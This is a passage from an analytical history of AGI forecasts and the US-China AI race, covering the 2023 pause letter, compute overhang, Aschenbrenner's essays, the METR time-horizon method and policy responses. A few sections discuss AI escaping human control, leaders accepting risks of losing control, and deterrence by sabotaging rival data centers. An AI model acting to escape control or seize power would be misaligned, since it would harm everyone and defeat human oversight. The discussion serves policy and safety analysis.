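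Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on March 9, two weeks before the date on the letter he signed. He announced it in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. He wasn't necessarily being hypocritical, since someone can prefer that everyone stop and still want to compete if they don't, as both sides did in the invented example of pausing. But a six-month pause by the leading companies would also benefit a newcomer, so Musk's signature is weak evidence that he was more worried about the race itself than about losing it.

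No government imposed a moratorium. In July seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one to have outsiders test their systems before release. In September Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The safety work that the institute had hoped for during a pause began while the companies continued to train new models.

### Rivals, and how to check on them

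Hinton did not sign the letter. "If people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't," he told CNN on May 2, adding that it was very hard to verify whether people had stopped. His forecast was almost the same as Bengio's, and he too thought stopping might be sensible, but they disagreed about whether a pause could happen. In the same interview, Hinton said China and the United States might agree on measures to keep AI from taking over, because both would lose if it did. His objection applies more to a pause by the United States alone than to the one the letter proposed, which was supposed to include all key actors.

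The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The institute suspected that the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure to continue, and said a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

The reply about catching up is reasonable for countries well behind the leaders, but less so for Google, which presented a competitor to GPT-4 nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. If OpenAI had stopped alone for six months, it could have lost most of that lead. The institute also admitted that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Ending the pause on time would have left that work unfinished, and extending it would have given rivals outside the agreement longer to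 catch up. In 2025 the institute abandoned the fixed term and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Hinton and Bengio forecast human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, so a six-month pause would have taken up between 2.5% and 10% of the remaining time. On that timeline, a laboratory that lost six months would have had at least four and a half years to recover. Fear of losing the race to AGI was therefore a poor reason to refuse a pause, though losing customers was a more immediate danger. The long wait also weakens the case for pausing, because researchers would have spent the six months studying systems far weaker than the ones they feared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023.

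To verify a pause, the institute suggested limiting the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers consider a good guide to the resulting system's power. Large runs occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so they are harder to hide than most software projects. But in March 2023 no government tracked them, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders didn't know where the limit would lie. Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit less restrictive. At the rate Epoch AI later estimated for language models, six months of progress makes the same amount of computation about 1.7 times as effective.

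That October, President Joe Biden ordered American developers to tell the government about very large training runs, defined by the amount of computation they used. So within a year of the letter, a computation threshold could serve as a legal rule, although companies reported their own runs and the order didn't apply to China.

The supporters' historical examples are weaker than their practical suggestions. The institute cited biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Those biologists worked mostly in universities and did not have $10 billion deals at stake. Bengio cited nuclear weapons treaties, but the main treaty against their spread opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

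### Piled-up computing power

Altman had published a more theoretical objection a month before the letter, in his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He also wrote there that at some point the most advanced developers might need to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models" (compute means computing power). The institute replied "That point is now", using his own proposal against him.

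In the essay, Altman distinguished the date of the first AGI from the speed of the take-off, meaning how quickly much more powerful successors follow it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow take-off were safest, for two reasons. Coordination seemed easier on a short timeline, presumably because only a few companies, all in the West, were then leading the field. There would also be less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that nobody has yet used to build the most capable AI it allows.

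During a pause, factories keep making chips and chips keep getting cheaper. When the pause ends, a developer can use the accumulated chips to train a system far beyond the last one, skipping the intermediate systems on which researchers would have found problems. If people learn most about safety from systems close to AGI, it may be worth forgoing a pause now to have more time when those systems exist.

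The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. The rough figures below assume, based on trends from earlier in this history, that the cost of the largest training runs rises 2.4-fold a year and that computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years.

| Length of pause | Possible jump if budgets keep growing | Possible jump if budgets stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
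| 2 years | 10 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | about 320 times | 4 times |

If researchers kept improving algorithms at the usual rate without large training runs to learn from, the six-month figure would rise from 1.8 to about 3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took nearly seventy times as much computation to train as its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3. So a six-month pause would have created a much smaller jump than the one OpenAI had just chosen to make.

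The objection is serious for a pause of several years, but developers could reduce the danger by raising the limit gradually afterwards, much as Altman had proposed. This would still leave unused chips for anyone willing to cheat, so a long pause probably has to cover chip purchases as well as training.

OpenAI's later spending fits Altman's argument badly. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production, and in 2025 OpenAI signed computing deals worth more than $1 trillion. If a chip shortage keeps the take-off slow, making far more chips would both bring AGI closer and speed up the take-off.

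A defender could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang, since developers see what each larger system can do as they go, and this is true of training. But once an AI can do AI research, the number of copies a company can run depends on how many chips it owns, including those it had been using to serve customers. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger of an overhang, in which case he can no longer use that danger as an argument against pausing.

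### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. None of those three company heads had signed the March letter.

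The statement requested no specific action, whereas the letter had asked their companies to stop a particular activity by a particular method. A signatory of the statement could therefore go on training larger models the next day without breaking a promise. It also mentioned neither the race nor a date for AGI. But the statement made it difficult to claim that the laboratories were racing because their leaders saw no danger.

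## Short timelines become a case for a national race, 2024 to mid-2025

In 2023, people mostly brought up China to explain why a pause would fail. Over the next two years, Washington began to treat China as a reason for the US government to join the race itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than its makers (Superalignment), made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published on June 4, 2024. *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would soon follow, and that the United States had to get there before China.

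### Counting powers of ten

The forecast in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* extends two trends. Developers had roughly tripled the computation used to train their largest models each year, an increase of about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms had been reducing the computation needed for a given result at about the same rate. Aschenbrenner multiplied the two to get "effective compute", which grew about tenfold a year.

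Between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the computation used in training rose by 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, though he admitted the comparison was flawed. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, which would bring an equally large jump in ability and could produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's work. He also counted on "unhobbling", his term for removing a model's handicaps, for example by giving it tools and letting it work through long projects as an agent.

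However, growing tenfold a year for four years gives a 10,000-fold increase, not a 100,000-fold one. Aschenbrenner thought it very likely that by the end of 2027 somebody would build a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, with 100 times the computation used for GPT-4. He thought a cluster costing over $100 billion, with 1,000 times as much, was plausible. Only the larger cluster, combined with his best guess of a 100-fold gain from algorithms, gives a 100,000-fold increase. The forecast therefore depends on much of the investment boom that belief in short timelines helps to create. Cheaper chips would not be enough, because he estimated that Moore's law at its best had delivered only a 10- to 30-fold improvement per decade.

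The weakest step is the one from computation to ability. Cotra had at least tried to estimate how much computation a transformative AI would need, while Aschenbrenner assumed that another jump as large as the last one would be enough. The trends can't be used to predict what level of human ability that jump would reach. He did discuss one reason the trends might not continue, which was that developers were running out of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), while a large public archive of web pages holds only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text more than about 16 times adds almost nothing. He expected the laboratories to find a way around this, partly because people inside them sounded confident.

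In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter objected in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. They did, but the date looks much less eccentric now. A forecast that Lifland and colleagues made in 2026 also points to 2027, although Greenblatt's is several years later. Aschenbrenner called his date "strikingly plausible" but gave no probability, so his forecast will be hard to score.

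### Where the forecast ends

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the change to come as suddenly as the American response to Covid in March 2020.

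He wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". But in the same essay he called the project the only sane option, and argued that if it was inevitable, starting earlier would be better. The full argument has six steps, with very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 | Measured trends and a guess about spending |
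| That is enough to automate AI research | A comparison with the previous jump |
| Automated research soon produces superintelligence | Reasoning about a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen run its course |
| A lead of a few months could decide a war | A judgment about military power |
| China will make its own attempt or steal the American models | A judgment about a rival government |
| The US government should take over, preferably early | A belief that it would do better than private companies |

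The forecast ends with superintelligence. The claims that follow are about war, China and the American government, and data on training runs cannot support them. Someone could accept that AGI will arrive in 2027 and reject those claims, or expect AGI in 2045 and still want the government to prepare.

Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge partly because he thought the companies' security was so poor that China could copy their models. He also thought that no chief executive should command what would amount to the world's most powerful weapon. He proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own projects, as the United States had once done with nuclear energy.

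His best argument for racing is that it could make AI safer. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A country that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can stop for six months at a dangerous moment and still finish first. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because in it the leader can be only as careful as their lead allows.

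Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then accept American terms or be easy to disarm. They also note that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. Their most practical objection is that a lead improves safety only if the government uses it for that purpose, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning it would act as its developers intend.

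Aschenbrenner gave an example of how hard that choice would be. Safety tests give unclear results and officials consider delaying the next training run by three months, but then they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He expected AI to make a decade's progress in a year at that stage, so a three-month delay would give up about two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. Officials would therefore be most tempted to keep their lead when safety most required them to give some of it up.

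### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, had approved the report.

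The recommendation defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different milestones, and the recommendation gives no date for either. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority for filling orders. Aschenbrenner had wanted a government project partly to keep superintelligence under control, a problem the recommendation does not mention.

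Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commission, but the evidence is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that his series was reportedly influential in US policy circles. But the commission didn't credit him in its recommendation, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project was much older. Altman had used it in his first email to Musk in 2015. In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The timing and the shared comparison therefore don't show that the commission took the idea from Aschenbrenner.

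The influence of AGI fears on American chip policy is better documented and began before his essays. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that people from that commission and from research groups worried about advanced AI moved into the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out, more officials came to believe that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. They responded mainly by trying to slow China down rather than by starting a crash program at home.

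In October 2024 Amodei also proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips, an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the China commissioners about their proposal and found that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China. By July 2025, Congress had still not created the proposed program.

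### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering and that anyone could download. President Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's AI order. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later cited R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke the order, though the model was too new to have caused the decision. On January 21, Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War".

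After DeepSeek released R1, US technology shares fell sharply and people began to talk of a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that later analysis found R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and that analysts dispute the low training cost DeepSeek reported. Forecasters who had followed those trends therefore had little reason to change their date for AGI. R1 showed people who hadn't followed them that the American lead was short, but it was not evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI.

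People also disagreed about what the United States should do in response to R1. Sacks saw it as a reason for less regulation, while several analysts saw it as a reason for stricter export controls, which would slow China without requiring America to speed up. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposed the controls and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. It probably would not have done so if it believed that a lead of a few months would decide who rules the world.

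At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes them, argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation.

That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. SETA's *America's AI dominance race* lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure and international diplomacy. The government promised to remove regulations, approve data centers faster, discourage states from making their own AI rules and buy more AI itself. It left private companies to build the AI.

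The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's writing, but several of the administration's leading AI officials rejected his forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology instead of China's. This is a race for market share, with no point at which one side gains control of the world. It doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, so evidence that AGI is further away would not end it.

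OpenAI's influence is easier to document than Aschenbrenner's. In its submission to the government for the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules on training data. Its influence is still hard to measure because the submission doesn't show why the White House agreed.

### What China is trying to do

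China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its most detailed recent strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy, and Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a vaguer commitment than a deadline or a budget. The state planning agency has compared AI to steam engines and electricity, technologies that spread through an economy over decades.

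Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks an AGI has to interact with the physical world, and doubts that ever-larger language models will produce one.

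China also has much less computing power. In mid-2025 the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in Epoch AI's data, and China had 15%, although the data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. The Chinese government had not combined the country's computing power into one national project, which it would probably need to do to reach AGI quickly by training ever-larger models.

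There is some evidence that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a 1 trillion yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. The bank's investment is about $137 billion over five years, which averages less than a tenth per year of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. The travel advice suggests that China wants to protect its AI secrets, but not necessarily that it is rushing. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

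The public evidence suggests there was no state-led sprint to AGI, at least up to early 2026, but it is less independent than it looks. Both papers against racing rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race talk (with Cave) and the study behind the Transformer article. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. A secret program would also leave few traces in official plans, although a very large one would need chips and electricity that other countries might notice.

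Even if China isn't racing to reach AGI first, the United States could lose its lead by stopping. An analysis by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, found that openly available models usually catch up with the best ones within months. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Chinese laboratories follow closely behind the American ones and would probably do so after superintelligence too. If American companies stopped for two years, Chinese companies could take the lead by continuing at their current pace. The race argument depends on rivals who won't stop, whether or not they are trying to win. But a government that hasn't staked its future on reaching AGI first may also be easier to persuade to accept limits.

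### Racing against a misjudged rival

Aschenbrenner's main historical example was the Manhattan Project. He described how the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about it. Officials were slow to respond, which Szilard believed delayed the project by at least a year. The full American effort began in December 1941, and in 1942 Germany decided against a full effort of its own. The delay therefore made no difference to the race with Germany, though nobody in Washington could have known that.

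Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but the Americans overestimated how close Germany was to having one. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

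The people who called R1 a Sputnik moment may not have been thinking of the fears of a missile gap that followed Sputnik. The launch was a real Soviet success, and after it American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was apparently four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built an even larger force.

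These cases don't prove that China is not racing. Chinese companies have advanced models, whereas Germany never came close to a bomb. Starting the Manhattan Project was also reasonable, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and the United States had no good way to find out what they were doing with it. The mistake is letting a project continue after its original reason has gone.

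*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also warns that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. It suggests that an American AGI project have its own intelligence division to monitor data centers' electricity use, chip smuggling and the most important Chinese researchers. This would help only if the division could also report that China was further behind than expected, and if someone was willing to slow down in response.

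### Whether speed helps the one who hurries

Katja Grace argued in Time magazine in May 2023 that developing AI quickly might be a mistake even for a selfish country. One side can win an ordinary arms race by building more weapons, but if AI escapes human control, the country that finishes first loses along with everyone else. She compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where everyone could get across by walking carefully but anyone who sprints might drown them all.

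In the earlier invented example, where AGI is near and the rival hurries regardless, hurrying scored better than pausing alone at a 20% risk of disaster. As that risk rises, both scores fall, but the score for hurrying falls faster, and pausing alone becomes the better choice above about 57%. If pausing only halves the risk, instead of cutting it to 5%, the threshold is about 71%.

Grace's argument therefore works for people who think that rushed AGI would probably end in disaster and that care would prevent it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can understand her argument and still race. The example is alarming because, with these numbers, a selfish developer would accept even a 50% risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control to avoid falling behind.

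Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes safety research less effective. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models, both as subjects to study and eventually as researchers. That is a good reason to build them at some point, but not to give researchers less time with each one. Much safety research also consists of measuring how dangerous a model is, and those measurements are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

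Even perfect control over AI would leave other dangers. A government could use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a rival could start a war to keep from being dominated. Laws and treaties that might prevent these outcomes take time, and AI can't speed up all of the negotiation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country can influence its rival in ways other than restraining itself.

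Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed one of these ways, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert action and cyberattacks, then by bombing data centers if those failed. Nobody would gain by racing, since every project would be likely to fail. Schmidt, through his commission, and Wang, through his advertisement, had helped promote the competition with China. The positions are compatible, because a country can compete in ordinary AI and still refuse to let anyone rush to build superintelligence.

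The threat works only if both sides believe in it and can tell what the other is building. Nuclear missiles are fairly easy to count, but a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. If companies learned to defend themselves against hackers, only military strikes would be left, and those would risk nuclear war between China and the United States. Better algorithms would also gradually reduce the need for huge data centers, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might gain some time, but they can't say whether it would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war. They prefer agreements with inspections and penalties, but admit that few people have worked out how to enforce them.

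Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the talk of a race itself. He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them benefit directly. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models used a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.

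Aschenbrenner may have invested because he believed his own forecast, but his fund also puts money into the construction that the forecast depends on. Talk of a race could also draw China into one, though the evidence for this is still mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

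## Scenarios, measured trends and expert panels, 2025 to August 2026

While policymakers in Washington began to describe AI as a race, the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting AGI almost as early as Aschenbrenner had. Other people spent 2025 and 2026 looking for better evidence. An evaluation group measured the length of tasks AI could complete, a small team wrote a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, and a standing panel of experts answered repeated surveys.

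### Dates from the company heads

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than all people combined | "Maybe" 2027 or 2028, almost certainly 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
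| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | End of President Trump's term in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | 2030 to 2035, possibly nearer 2030 |

By early December 2026, only Musk's first deadline had passed. When it passed, the best AI that outside evaluators had tested could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Many people could still complete long projects that the AI couldn't, so Musk was wrong on any ordinary reading of his forecast. It is hard to say how wrong he was, because he had called the outcome "increasingly likely" without giving a probability.

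Amodei's forecast window runs until the end of 2027. Anthropic similarly told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. But FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks changes in well-known forecasters' predictions, lists Amodei among those whose dates moved later during 2025.

Altman's prediction is the hardest to score because he didn't say what would count as AGI. If Brockman was right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, it has already come true. If AGI means AI that does all desk work better than top experts, the question is still open. OpenAI has also set itself a more testable goal, an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. In November 2026 it said it was "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its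 own development?*

These executives see new models months before the public does, and they know things outsiders don't, such as which experiments have worked and how many chips are on order. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters gave a little weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated AI research soon. They reasoned that if no insiders thought AI could take over coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do think so is some evidence for it.

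The executives also need tens of billions of dollars from investors, who are more likely to invest if they think AGI is close. In a large expert panel in 2025, the forecasts of industry staff did not clearly differ from those of economists, academics and policy specialists. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for the five leading companies, so this is weak evidence of what insiders think.

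Some critics see the dates as a sales technique. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which soon leads to disappointment, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilization at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can attract money and attention for years. Venture capitalists help sustain it because they look for companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously, and they need stories about the future to choose among them.

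This explanation fits talk of a glorious future better than it fits forecasts with deadlines, which can be checked. Musk's deadline has passed and his forecast was wrong, and Amodei's can be judged in 2028. A forecast also isn't false just because someone profits from it. Belsunces Gonçalves makes the stronger point that, through the money involved, even a cynical forecast can help create the technology it describes.

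### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California, produces the measurement that many forecasters now rely on most. Ordinary AI tests last only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, and scores on one test can't be compared with scores on the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts very easy and very hard tasks on a single scale by timing how long people take to do them.

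| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out which of four files contains a script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

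The method has four steps:

1. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. The first version had 170 tasks and used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.
2. Run each AI about eight times on every task, and let a program mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
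4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the AI's 50% time horizon.

If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.86. It then succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks, 36% on four-hour tasks and 12% on 20-hour tasks. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as in this example.

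A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average, and the odds vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

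Kwa and colleagues tested models going back to 2019. GPT-2, from that year, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured many of the models again. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days, a little over four months, so growth had sped up. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, because METR had calculated 165 days for the same recent years with the old ones.

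Later models continued the faster trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about three hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May 2026 METR estimated about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An increase from three hours to 16 in nine months means the time horizon doubled in a little under four months, on average.

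### From a trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would be able to do a month of a person's work, which they took to be 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate for a 50% success rate was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

The same calculation can start from Mythos Preview in May 2026, which had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. Reaching 167 hours from the 50% horizon would take 3.4 doublings, or 14 months at four months per doubling. Starting from the 80% horizon, it would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 months.

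| Length of task | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 50% | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One month (167 hours) | 80% | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 50% | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 80% | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

These dates span more than four years even though they all start from one model. Anyone who says AI "can do a month's work by 2027" has chosen the lower success rate and the faster trend. That success rate may be good enough for programming when a test quickly shows whether the code works, but it would be useless for a job where one undetected mistake is expensive. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and points out that reliability has been the main weakness of this kind of AI.

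Recent progress can also look different at the two success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model in late 2025, more than double METR's first estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. At 80%, the horizon was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. Less than six months later, Mythos Preview reached three hours at 80%.

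### What the measurement leaves out

METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, giving points for features such as a changing environment or limited resources. The longer tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI did worse on the messier tasks but was improving on them at a similar rate to the tidier ones.

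The human times are also questionable. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of its own programming jobs as the staff who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the project might finish it in fifteen minutes. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

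By then METR was also running out of tasks hard enough for the models. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and it warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

These problems can shift a forecast more if they affect the horizon's growth rate than if they affect its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every four months, an error of 2.3 times shifts a forecast by about five months. Assuming one doubling every seven months instead of four can shift it by more than two years.

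Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their progress in those years was probably less impressive than the chart suggests. Horizons kept growing exponentially in later models, which were well past this range.

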